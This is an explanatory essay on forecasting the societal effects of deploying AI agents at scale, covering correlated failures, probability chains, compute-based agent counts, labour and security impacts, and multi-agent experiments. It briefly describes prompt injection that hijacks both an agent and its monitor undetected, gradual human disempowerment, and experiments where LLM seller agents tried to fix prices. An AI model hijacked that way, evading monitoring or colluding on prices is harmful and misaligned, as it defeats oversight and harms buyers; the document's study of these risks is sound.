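# Forecasting the Societal Consequences of Deploying AI Agents at Scale

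## What is being forecast, and the terms used to forecast it

AI agents are software systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most today run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, reports that their deployment rose sharply in 2025 and kept rising into 2026, and that they became more autonomous over the same period. Tens or hundreds of millions of agents may soon run at once. Developers, governments and researchers want to know in advance how that would affect work, security, markets and politics. To judge their forecasts, a reader needs to know what is being forecast and how to tell a good forecast from a bad one.

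### Agents and chatbots

There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an explainer for the French data protection authority, cites a report that found around ten definitions. These overlap a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis with input from more than 30 countries, emphasizes the use of tools, interaction with an environment, and little or no human oversight. For forecasting purposes, an AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps toward a goal, with limited human supervision. "Agentic AI" often means something larger. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term for systems in which several coordinated agents divide up a task.

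A wholesaler that receives 3,000 invoices a month could use either a chatbot or an agent to help process them. With a chatbot, a clerk pastes in an invoice and asks whether it matches the order. The chatbot answers, and the clerk decides whether to pay. With an agent, the firm gives a standing instruction to pay valid invoices by their due date. The agent opens the mailbox, extracts the supplier and amount from each attachment, looks up the purchase order and checks whether the details match. If they do, it schedules a bank transfer. Otherwise, it emails the supplier and waits for a reply. After each action, the software feeds the result back to the language model, which generates the next step. A manager may approve transfers above some amount, or may see only a monthly summary.

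The difference is who acts. Darous defines it as the ability to change the state of other systems rather than only access information. The difference is one of degree. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes systems as more agentic as they pursue more complex goals in more complex environments, plan and adapt independently, and act directly. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses four scales: autonomy, efficacy (how far the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. The invoice agent has considerable autonomy and moves real money, but it is not at all general. A forecast about "a million agents" means little unless it specifies where they fall on such scales.

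### From one firm to an economy

Suppose the agent has a fault that makes it pay a supplier's corrected invoice as though it were a new bill. The firm pays twice, the supplier owes it a refund, and an accountant finds the discrepancy at the end of the month. These are direct effects, meaning what a single agent does to its user or to the people it deals with. They can be serious, but the firm can test the agent for them, and a contract can settle who bears the loss.

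Suppose a million firms use the same agent, and the fault strikes any given firm in one week out of a hundred. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances, which makes copies cheap. If the agents fail independently, about 10,000 firms pay twice each week, and the number varies little (its standard deviation is about 100). Banks and accountants would adapt to that. But if the agents share one fault and one trigger, such as a tax change that makes every supplier reissue its bills, no firm pays twice for 99 weeks, and then a million do in the hundredth. The average is still 10,000 a week, but in that one week firms run short of cash and draw on their credit lines at the same time, and some of them miss payroll.

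This is a correlated failure, in which many agents fail at the same time or in the same way because they share a model, data or infrastructure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) develops the same contrast mathematically. When agents use separate models, a fault stays local and its effect averages out as the number of agents grows, but a fault in a shared model reaches every agent at once. The paper uses illustrative parameters rather than data from a real market, so it supports the reasoning but doesn't show how large the danger is.

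A second agent can check the first, but *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents on the same underlying model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, in which case the checker misses the first agent's error. Using a checker from another company helps less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even across companies. The study used exam questions and models that are now old, so the 60% is not an estimate for agents handling money, but it does weaken the assumption that models from different companies fail independently.

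Indirect effects result from many agents being used together and from society's reaction to them. Some come from feedback. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) says that when agents with correlated errors act on a shared market, their errors compound over time. For example, a supplier's agent might count a double payment as income and order more stock. Other indirect effects come from how people respond. Banks might hold suspicious duplicate payments for a day, fraudsters might start sending fake corrections, and bookkeepers might lose one kind of work and perhaps gain another.

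Indirect effects can arise without any fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents with similar models and training data may converge on similar strategies without any agreement between their owners. If every invoice agent works perfectly and pays on the last permitted day, small suppliers across the economy wait longer for their money. Kim and colleagues simulated a comparable case in hiring, in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently and at random.

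Writers on AI often call such effects "systemic risks", but the term has more than one meaning. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise from changes in behaviour, organisations and social structures, which is close to indirect effects. The EU's AI Act uses it for risks from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models.

### The chain from capability to consequence

A forecast about mass deployment has to answer five linked questions. The first is what agents can do, such as whether one can handle invoices without a clerk. The second is how many agents there will be, which depends on how much computing power exists to run them and at what price. The third is whether organisations will adopt them, since a cheap and capable agent can sit unused for years because the auditors object to it. The fourth is how agents will behave together, including whether they share faults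 and how they react to one another. The fifth is how society will respond. Even a perfect forecast of capability therefore leaves most of these questions open. Bengio and colleagues make the general point that the social impact of a given level of capability depends on where people deploy the systems, how they use them and how others respond.

Uncertainty compounds along the chain, so an outcome can be unlikely even when every link is likely. Suppose a forecaster is assessing the claim that by 2030 a shared fault in invoice agents will cause a payments failure so bad that a central bank has to step in. If the forecaster gives each of the five links a 70% chance of going the way the claim requires, the probability of the whole chain is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. This result is sensitive to the estimate for each link. At 60% per link it falls to 8%, and at 80% it rises to 33%.

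The multiplication is valid only if every step is necessary and each figure is conditional on the steps before it. The steps here are not all necessary, because a payments failure could also come from an outage at a cloud provider that most of the agents depend on. The 17% excludes that route. A second, independent route with the same probability would raise the total to 31%.

Conditional probabilities are easier to get wrong. The figure for adoption must be the chance that firms adopt agents given that agents are already capable and plentiful, which is surely higher than today's estimate without that condition. If the four later figures rise to 80%, 85%, 90% and 90%, the overall product is 39%. Conditioning can also lower a figure. If a million invoice agents are in use, regulators will have had years to notice them, so the chance that nobody catches the fault in time may be well below 70%.

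A forecaster who splits an outcome into enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. The standard example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, as Grindley recounts in *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*. According to *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), Silver assigned 50% to each of six stages, which multiply to 1.6%. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a candidate who has survived five stages is evidently stronger than he first seemed, and deserves far more than 50% at the sixth. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* tests the method against prediction markets. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while the markets gave him 74%. People also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all, which makes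 long chains of events look far too likely, and arguments about AI leave plenty of room for both mistakes.

### Probabilities and how to score them

A probability forecast states how likely an event is instead of predicting yes or no. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that, by the end of next year, at least one in ten mid-sized firms will let an agent pay invoices without approval. The event must be described precisely enough for someone to determine later whether it happened.

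Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of an event among similar past cases. If 6 of 20 earlier office technologies reached a tenth of firms within two years of launch, the base rate is 30%, and the forecaster adjusts it for how invoice agents differ from those technologies. Choosing the similar cases is the hard part, because an invoice agent resembles a spreadsheet in some ways and an outsourced bookkeeper in others, and each comparison gives a different base rate.

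Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if about 70% of the events to which she gave that probability happened. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts. A forecaster can be well calibrated without telling anyone anything new, by answering every question with the correct base rate.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for moving away from the base rate when they are right to do so. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The 70% forecast above scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if firms adopt the agents and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they don't. Saying 50% earns 0.25 either way. A forecaster who says 95% scores 0.0025 or 0.9025, so confident mistakes are expensive.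 Exaggeration doesn't pay either: someone who really believes 70% can expect an average of 0.21 by saying so and 0.27 by saying 95%. (Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every figure, and some tournaments use it.)

On this measure Silver's 2% earned 0.96, almost the worst possible score. One bad score doesn't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, since events that a perfectly calibrated person gives a 2% chance still happen one time in fifty. Arbital says a low starting figure may have been reasonable but objects to the 50% for the later stages. Silver was more critical of himself, and wrote that he and his staff had not merely been unlucky. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are similarly hard to evaluate, because the probabilities are often small and there may be only one outcome to score.

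### Conditional forecasts and scenarios

A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens, such as rapid AI progress. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and puts the risk of the payments failure at 20% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Her overall forecast is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.074, or about 7%, so reporting the 20% as her overall forecast would overstate it almost threefold. The 20% can be scored only if rapid progress happens. A conditional forecast also doesn't show that the condition causes the outcome. For example, payments failures might be more common in years when governments restrict agents only because governments tend to impose restrictions when trouble is already visible.

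A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future and does not in itself give a probability. The detail helps readers see how one event leads to the next, but each added detail is one more thing that must come true for the scenario to happen. On 22 February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a scenario written as a market report from June 2028. In it, AI agents have displaced white-collar workers, US unemployment is 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* notes that Citrini described the text as a "scenario, not a prediction".

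### Why these outcomes are hard to judge

Forecasters of the mass deployment of AI agents have few precedents from which to estimate a base rate, and they must wait a long time to learn whether their forecasts were right. CSET judged that the ability to assess agents' real-world impacts was very limited. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. An older version of this problem is the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects become clear only once it is too widespread to change easily.

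Forecasts can also change what they describe. The day after Citrini's scenario appeared, the Dow Jones index fell 822 points, or 1.7%, and several companies named in the scenario lost value. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. City AM points to two other causes, new US tariffs and an AI coding tool, released the same day, that sent IBM's shares down 13%. According to *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026), many economists thought the scenario unsound, and one at Bank of America compared the selling to a bank run started by a false rumour, which can still cause a bank to fail.

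A warning can also prevent the event it forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives the invoice failure a 40% chance, banks respond by holding duplicate payments for a day, and the failure never happens. Her Brier score is 0.16, which is worse than the 0.0004 of a colleague who said 2% and persuaded nobody to act.

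## Reasoning from mechanisms and quantities

Even before mass deployment and without precedents, a forecaster can count the inputs that agents need and work out how many agents those inputs could support. She can also trace the steps by which large numbers of agents would change what firms, attackers and governments do.

### From memory chips to working hours

Li and Bye (2026) made such a count in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. They started from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, because its scarcity limits how many AI processors manufacturers can make. From projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027, they calculated how many processors equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 chip the memory could equip. They then multiplied that number by the number of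 agents each processor can run at the same time. They counted one agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. An invoice agent that works for ten minutes a day would therefore count as less than a hundredth of an agent.

The last step converts agents into workers. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 employees (168 ÷ 40). Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a listing of the group's research, gives a range of 33 to 171 million concurrent agents if they all use frontier models, the most capable available. Multiplying by 4.2 gives 139 to 718 million full-time equivalents, which Li and Bye round to 140 to 700 million. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

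The same hardware could run far more agents with a more efficient model. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, Li and Bye estimate about 1.9 billion concurrent agents, or 8 billion full-time equivalents, roughly one for every person alive. That is 11 to 58 times the frontier figure, so the choice of model changes the result more than the uncertainty within the frontier estimate, which spans a factor of five.

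The number of agents a processor can serve efficiently depends on how much text each request carries. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia processors running Kimi K2.6, a large open model. When each request carries 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), adding simultaneous sessions raises the rack's total output up to about 870 sessions, or 12 per processor. With 25,000 tokens, the limit falls to about 130 sessions, fewer than 2 per processor. Agents' requests are long because they include a history of earlier steps, so each processor can serve fewer of them efficiently. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a benchmark that uses real coding sessions, with inputs averaging about 27,000 tokens.

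Past that point an operator can still add agents, but each one runs more slowly. Artificial Analysis therefore publishes a curve for each system, with total output on one axis and speed per request on the other. Any count of agents corresponds to one point on that curve, and an operator willing to accept slower agents could report more of them on the same machines.

Earlier estimates used a similar method with less data. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, divides the available computing power by the computing power that one AI system needs, and reviews three earlier estimates. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, assumed that OpenAI could run GPT-4 on the computers that had trained it. Training took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. At 10¹² operations per token, the same computers could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson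 treated 10 tokens a second as the output of one person, which gave 300,000 copies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected millions of copies of a future system, eventually working at ten or more times human speed.

Those two had in mind a system that could do almost any professional's job. Li and Bye count sessions of models that already exist, so their session count is firmer but converts less reliably into a number of workers. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* summarises an October 2026 test on tasks from the group's own work, in which frontier models handled the well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the open-ended parts. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. But agents often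 work much faster than people, so an hour of agent time can match several hours of a clerk's work.

The factor of 4.2 is as doubtful as the chip figures, because it assumes that every agent has useful work at every hour of the week. If agents do useful work a quarter of the time, each one replaces the hours of about one employee, and the frontier range drops to between 35 and 180 million. Epoch AI's earlier *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* reported much wider uncertainty. It estimated 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and counted only work on tasks that AI could already do.

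### What the agents would have to earn

Somebody has to pay for this computing power. Li and Bye assume that only 20% of it serves paying customers, at current API prices, which are what developers charge for metered use of their models. Even then, the agents would bring in between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has recently grown fivefold each year, and at that rate it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The hardware therefore implies sales several times larger than the developers would reach by continuing their current growth, which is already faster than any other company their size has achieved.

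The assumption about prices is doubtful. Epoch AI also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which is 13-fold a year. A 13-fold cut would reduce the value of the same sales to between $0.2 and $0.4 trillion. Average prices fall more slowly because customers keep moving to newer, more expensive models. Lower prices also make new uses worth paying for. Total spending would rise only if a 13-fold price cut increased usage more than 13-fold, which can't be determined from the number of chips.

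In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests, and that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion. Supply was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold. At the top of both ranges, supply is five times demand, but the ratio shrinks by a factor of 10 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 2.9 each year, so demand would overtake supply in about 18 months. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured faster growth in the capacity to run agents, and at that rate demand would take about two years to overtake supply. The 4 billion figure assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses as much as Apple reportedly permits some of its engineers.

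By October, Li and Bye were asking whether the expanding supply might produce a glut of agents rather than a shortage. In a shortage, the firms that can pay most would get the agents, and everyone else would make do with smaller models. In a glut, owners of idle processors would cut prices until someone used them, and some uses that are worthwhile only at low prices, such as spam and fraud, are harmful.

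Deployment can also fall short of capacity for more practical reasons. Chips can't run until builders finish the data centres, and Li and Bye note that construction delays could push their dates back. Developers also use chips to train new models, and the companies best known for agents control only part of the stock. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A firm that can afford an agent to handle invoices may still refuse to give it bank credentials.

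### Adoption races

Knowing how many agents will be deployed is not enough to predict how they will affect people. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper by OpenAI staff (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), is mainly about keeping individual agents safe and accountable, but it also gives an early list of four kinds of indirect effect that would probably need a response from society as a whole. They were reasoning well ahead of the evidence, since their example of a current system, GPT-4, could in their judgment complete only a limited range of real-world tasks.

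Adoption races are the simplest of the four. A firm benefits at once if it deploys an agent that succeeds at a task on average, without checking for rare, important cases where it fails. Its rivals can see the benefit but not the flaw, so they deploy the agent too for fear of losing customers. Shavit and colleagues give the example of agents that write software quickly but occasionally leave serious security holes. If one company ships unreviewed code, its competitors feel pressure to do the same, and eventually every company's software is open to attack, although each would have preferred to go slower.

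Some invented numbers make the structure visible. The table gives one firm's profit, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival reviews the code | Rival skips review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm reviews the code** | 10 | 6 |
| **Firm skips review** | 12 | 7 |

The firm earns more by skipping review whether its rival reviews (12 against 10) or skips (7 against 6). The rival faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 7, although each would earn 10 if both reviewed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

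Suppose that a firm that skips review must pay for the resulting damage, at an expected cost of 3. Skipping then earns 9 if the competitor reviews and 4 if it doesn't, while reviewing earns 10 or 6. Reviewing is more profitable in both cases, so the race stops. Whether a race happens depends on who bears the cost of the rare failure, and courts, insurers and regulators can change that. This is partly why Shavit and colleagues spend most of their paper on accountability. The argument is strongest where the damage falls on outsiders or arrives years later, and weakest where customers can observe quality and punish carelessness themselves.

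A developer can use a second model to monitor an agent, but if that model is as large as the agent's and processes everything the agent writes, the cost of running the system may double. Shavit and colleagues expect competing firms to cut such monitoring so they can charge less than their rivals.

### Displaced work

Older software automated routine tasks. Shavit and colleagues argue that agents make more tasks routine enough to automate, because they can adapt to unexpected conditions, gather context and learn a user's preferences. Some workers lose their jobs because an agent can do all of their work. Others keep their jobs but lose bargaining power, because their skill is no longer rare. Still others produce more and earn more, or use agents to learn a new trade.

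Which of these dominates depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. For example, a bookkeeper might spend 80% of her time on invoices and 20% on disputes with suppliers. If an agent takes over the invoices, she can serve five times as many firms. If lower fees double the number of firms that buy bookkeeping, the trade needs only two-fifths of its former staff. If the number grows sixfold, because small traders who used to do their own books now pay for the service, the trade needs a fifth more people than before.

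Economists have since built models that separate these possibilities. RAND, an American research institute, modelled two extremes: a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", in which agents do tasks at least as well as people and can replicate themselves. A textbook production function, simpler than RAND's analysis, shows why the distinction matters. Output is Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital such as buildings and machines, L is labour, and A is productivity. Suppose that agents as good as human workers double L while K stays the same. Output rises by 59%, to 2^(2/3) times its old level. Wages, which in this model equal the output an extra worker adds, fall by 21%, to 2^(−1/3) times their old level, and the agents' owners receive the income the agents earn. If AI is instead only a tool and raises A by 59%, output and wages both rise by 59%.

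If investors double K as well, output doubles and wages return to where they started. However, human labour grows slowly, while owners of hardware can add agents as fast as they can buy chips. For any task that agents do as well as people, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than an agent costs, and that cost has been falling quickly. Workers are safest in tasks where agents still need them, such as signing off accounts or calming an angry supplier. Real economies contain both kinds of task, and the proportions change with each new AI model. In a 2026 survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five US workers said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor.

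Gains would also spread unevenly among firms. Large companies can afford to run more agents and may own data they could use to train better ones. Small companies would gain access to expertise they could not afford to hire. Shavit and colleagues leave open which effect would be larger.

### Attack and defence

Many protections depend on a limit that nobody designed. Shavit and colleagues point out that companies can rely on people to monitor their networks and respond to intrusions because the number of human attackers is limited. If agents can do most of an attacker's work while defence stays manual, there will be more attacks than the staff can handle. But networks will become safer than they are now if monitoring and response turn out to be easier to automate than attacks.

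Suppose a security team can investigate 100 alerts a day and attackers set off 80. If agents let the attackers try ten times as often, 800 alerts arrive and the team can't investigate 700 of them. If the company's own agents can resolve 90% of alerts without help, 80 reach the team, as before. If they can resolve 95%, only 40 do, and the defenders are better off than before. Who gains therefore depends on a few percentage points in one capability, and a forecaster can't work out that percentage from the mechanism alone. Polls that Epoch AI and Ipsos ran in June and September 2026 detected no increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents, though polls of individuals would miss much of what happens to companies.

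The company's agents are also new targets. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding an instruction in a document it reads. Shavit and colleagues add that the same text may hijack the monitoring system that reads the agent's records, leaving the attack undetected.

The same reasoning applies beyond computer security. Shavit and colleagues expect agents to upset many social arrangements that assume a task takes a certain amount of effort. For example, writing a complaint to an ombudsman takes an afternoon, so few people do it and the office can read every one. When an agent can write one in a minute, the office has to find another way to separate serious grievances from the rest, even if every complainant is honest.

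### Correlated failure

The number of spare staff a firm needs also depends on whether its agents' faults are independent or shared, the same distinction that the invoice example illustrated for a whole economy. Suppose a lender runs 1,000 loan-approval agents, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents fail each day, with a standard deviation of 3.1, and more than 20 fail on fewer than 0.2% of days. Enough staff to cover for 20 agents will therefore almost always suffice. If all 1,000 agents share a single fault, the average is still 10 failures a day, but the agents all fail together on 1% of days. The same staff then have nothing to do on 99% of days, and on the other 1% they can cover for only 20 agents, which leaves the work of 980 undone.

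Real systems fall between these extremes. If n agents each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' failures is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of failures is √(np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ]). With 1,000 agents and p = 0.01, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 10.4. With a million agents, the same correlation makes it about 100 times what it would be if failures were independent. A correlation that hardly matters within one firm can therefore account for most of the variation in failures across an economy, so the overlap in errors that Kim and colleagues found between companies' models is worrying even though it is far from complete.

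Shavit and colleagues use a loan-approval chatbot to explain why firms underprepare for simultaneous failures. The chatbot usually fails on 1% of applications, independently of one another, and a few employees handle those cases. Then a rare fault takes down every copy at once, and lending stops. If the firm receives 1,000 applications a day and the chance of such a fault is one in a thousand each day, the average number of daily failures rises only from 10 to about 11. There is also a 69% chance that a full year of records contains no such fault, which would leave an employee who asks for more reserve staff with no data to support the request. If the firm has stopped training loan officers, it may be unable to hire reserve staff at any price.

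A common model also has an advantage that Shavit and colleagues do not discuss, which is that one update repairs every copy once the developer finds the fault. A thousand different models would rarely fail together, but someone would have to find and fix their faults one at a time. Whether a common model is better depends on how quickly people notice a shared fault and whether the damage done by then is reversible. For example, an outage that delays loans by a day is tolerable, but a day of wrongly sent payments may not be.

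### Interactions among agents and the loss of human influence

The four effects in the 2023 list mostly concern people and firms that use agents against or alongside each other. Hammond and colleagues (2025) paid more attention to interactions between the agents themselves, and sorted the failures by the agents' goals. Agents with compatible goals may still miscoordinate, as when a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent each wait for the other to confirm an order. Agents with opposed goals may come into conflict, such as a bidding war that costs both owners more than the prize is worth. Agents may also cooperate when society would rather they competed. For instance, sellers' agents may keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers, a possibility researchers have begun to test in experiments.

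The taxonomy also lists conditions that make such failures more likely, including private information, an inability to make credible promises, and selection pressure. Selection pressure can cause problems that no developer intended. If customers abandon invoice agents that give way in disputes, stubborn agents become more common, and after a few years disputes take longer. Testing one agent in isolation cannot reveal this kind of problem. Testers can use the taxonomy to decide what to look for, but it doesn't estimate how often any of this would happen.

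Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments, markets and cultural institutions serve the public reasonably well partly because these institutions depend on people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, firms need employees and customers, and media need an audience. As AI systems supply more of the labour, and eventually make more of the decisions, that dependence weakens. People then have less economic leverage to resist further replacement, while the institutions that might have protected them also come to need them less. In this account, people could lose control without any AI system rebelling or any single decision appearing to give control away.

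Dependence on agents makes the process hard to reverse. Shavit and colleagues compared deeply embedded agents to the banking system and the electric grid, which nobody can switch off without major disruption. A city whose benefits office had run on agents for ten years could still legally stop using them, but it might no longer employ anyone who knows how to calculate a benefit.

The disempowerment argument depends on whether people lose influence when their work is no longer needed. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political power in most democracies, because they vote and own property. People who own the companies and chips behind the agents would also keep an income and a say without working, and Epoch AI has published a survey of proposals for spreading that ownership widely. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners live in societies whose governments still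 depend on other people's work. No society has yet done without human work altogether, so no existing case can settle the question.

### Cheaper expertise, faster research and stronger defence

The same step-by-step reasoning applies to benefits. Suppose a tenant has a dispute worth $400. A lawyer costs $600 and would win 80% of the time, so hiring one loses money on average and the tenant gives up. An agent costs $20 and wins only 40% of the time, but using it still leaves the tenant $140 ahead on average. The largest gains go to people who previously had no help, and comparing agents with professionals would miss those gains. Shavit and colleagues liken this to smartphones, which brought internet access to many people who had lacked it, although gaps remain. The benefit shrinks if landlords get agents too, or if new claims overwhelm the tribunal.

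More autonomy can also save time for professionals who stay in charge. In another example from Shavit and colleagues, software that only classifies scans makes a radiologist slightly more efficient. An agent that also compiles the report and asks patients basic follow-up questions might let the radiologist see many more patients.

Research could speed up because developers can copy a capable AI researcher at little cost. A problem that employs twenty specialists today might have twenty thousand agents working on it. How much this helps depends on how far the work can be divided. Suppose a project would take one team ten years, with nine years of analysis that agents can divide among themselves and a clinical trial that must run for one year. Nine times the research effort cuts the total to two years. A million times the effort cuts it to just over one year, and no number of agents can bring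 it below one year. Phil Trammell argued more broadly in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work may limit progress even with millions of virtual AI researchers. A limited speedup could still be enormously valuable, for example if medical research went ten times faster.

In computer security, defenders can search their own software before anyone else sees it, an advantage that the count of alerts leaves out. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the developer's agents find and repair 90 before release. An attacker with an equally good but unrelated agent finds 9 of the remaining 10. An attacker who uses the same agent may find none, because it misses the same flaws as the agent that did the repairs. The correlation between agents that makes other failures worse helps the defender here. The advantage disappears if attackers get a better model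 before defenders do, or if customers never install the repaired version.

### Likelihood and net effect

An upper bound is useful mainly for ruling out forecasts. If a forecast for 2027 requires a billion agents to run on frontier models at once, it conflicts with Epoch's hardware estimate, and anyone making it has to explain where the extra chips would come from. Ten million agents would fit within the estimate, but a forecast that requires them could still be unlikely.

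The list of mechanisms is similarly limited to routes that someone thought of and could describe step by step, and vivid routes are easier to think of than likely ones. Shavit and colleagues warned readers to "expect the unexpected", since nobody could have foreseen all the ways society adjusted to electricity or computers.

Whether the good effects outweigh the bad depends on their sizes, even in a simple case. Suppose the lender saves $10,000 a day by using agents, and a day on which they all fail costs $5 million. If the chance of such a day is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $5,000 a day and the agents are worth using. If the chance is one in 400, the expected loss is $12,500 a day, which is more than the agents save. The lender could learn little about which chance is right from a year without a failure, since such a year has a 69% probability in the first case and 40% in the second.

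## Simulations and controlled experiments

Researchers can simulate some of these mechanisms on a small scale. They start several copies of a language model, give each a goal and a description of its situation, and let the copies exchange messages or respond to one another's moves. Then they measure what the group does. They repeat the simulation many times because a model's output varies between runs.

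In older types of computer simulation, the researcher writes the agents' behaviour as equations. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, report that economic output rises faster than the number of agents, but they assumed this by multiplying output by 1 + 0.07p², where p is the number of agents per worker. When the agents are language models, nobody specifies their behaviour in advance, so the group can do something the researcher did not expect.

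### Conventions

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) describe one of the best-known experiments, a naming game, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They repeatedly drew two agents at random from a population of 24 and asked each to pick a name from a list of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a group. The experiment used four models, three from Meta's Llama family and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and populations of each came to agree on a single name. Populations of 200 agents also came to agree on a single name.

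Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with only two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. A developer who tested only a single agent's first choice would have found no bias. But after two failed rounds, the agent chose M 85% of the time with one history and Q only 45% of the time with the mirror-image history. Such asymmetries accumulated over many interactions and made M more likely to win.

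Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter, to find how many were needed to overturn a settled convention. In comparable experiments with people, the tipping point is about 25% of the group. Among the agents, it ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, and it also depended on which letter the group had settled on. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any pressure. An attacker who controlled 2% of the agents in a population might therefore redirect all of them or have no effect, depending on the model.

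Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models had probably read about naming games and could be reproducing the published outcome. Ashery and colleagues replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that contamination is an important problem in this kind of research but does not explain their findings. A later study, Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), partly supports them. Bin Tareaf ran the game on twelve small open models, and ten usually formed conventions, but all the agents had seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, seven of the eight models tested still agreed every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Some of the earlier speed had come from copies of one model favouring the same names rather than adapting to one another.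 Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the names from the start.

### Sellers' agents and prices

Price experiments are closer to the commercial uses that forecasters worry about. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) built a metals market with language-model agents as its five sellers and five buyers. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to every seller and $100 to every buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Each session lasted 30 rounds, and in half of the sessions the sellers could message one another.

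Sellers who could talk asked for more than $90, and their asking prices drew closer together. But buyers could refuse those prices, and the average trade price was $90.52 with messaging and $87.71 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The sellers who talked also made less total profit. The agents tried to fix prices but did not clearly gain from it. Price fixing may be easier with only two sellers. In *Shall We Team Up* (2024), the agents of two competing firms talked and gradually raised their prices, reaching the cartel price after about 200 rounds. The paper interprets the slow climb as a sign that the agents were not recalling a known answer, which they could have used from the start.

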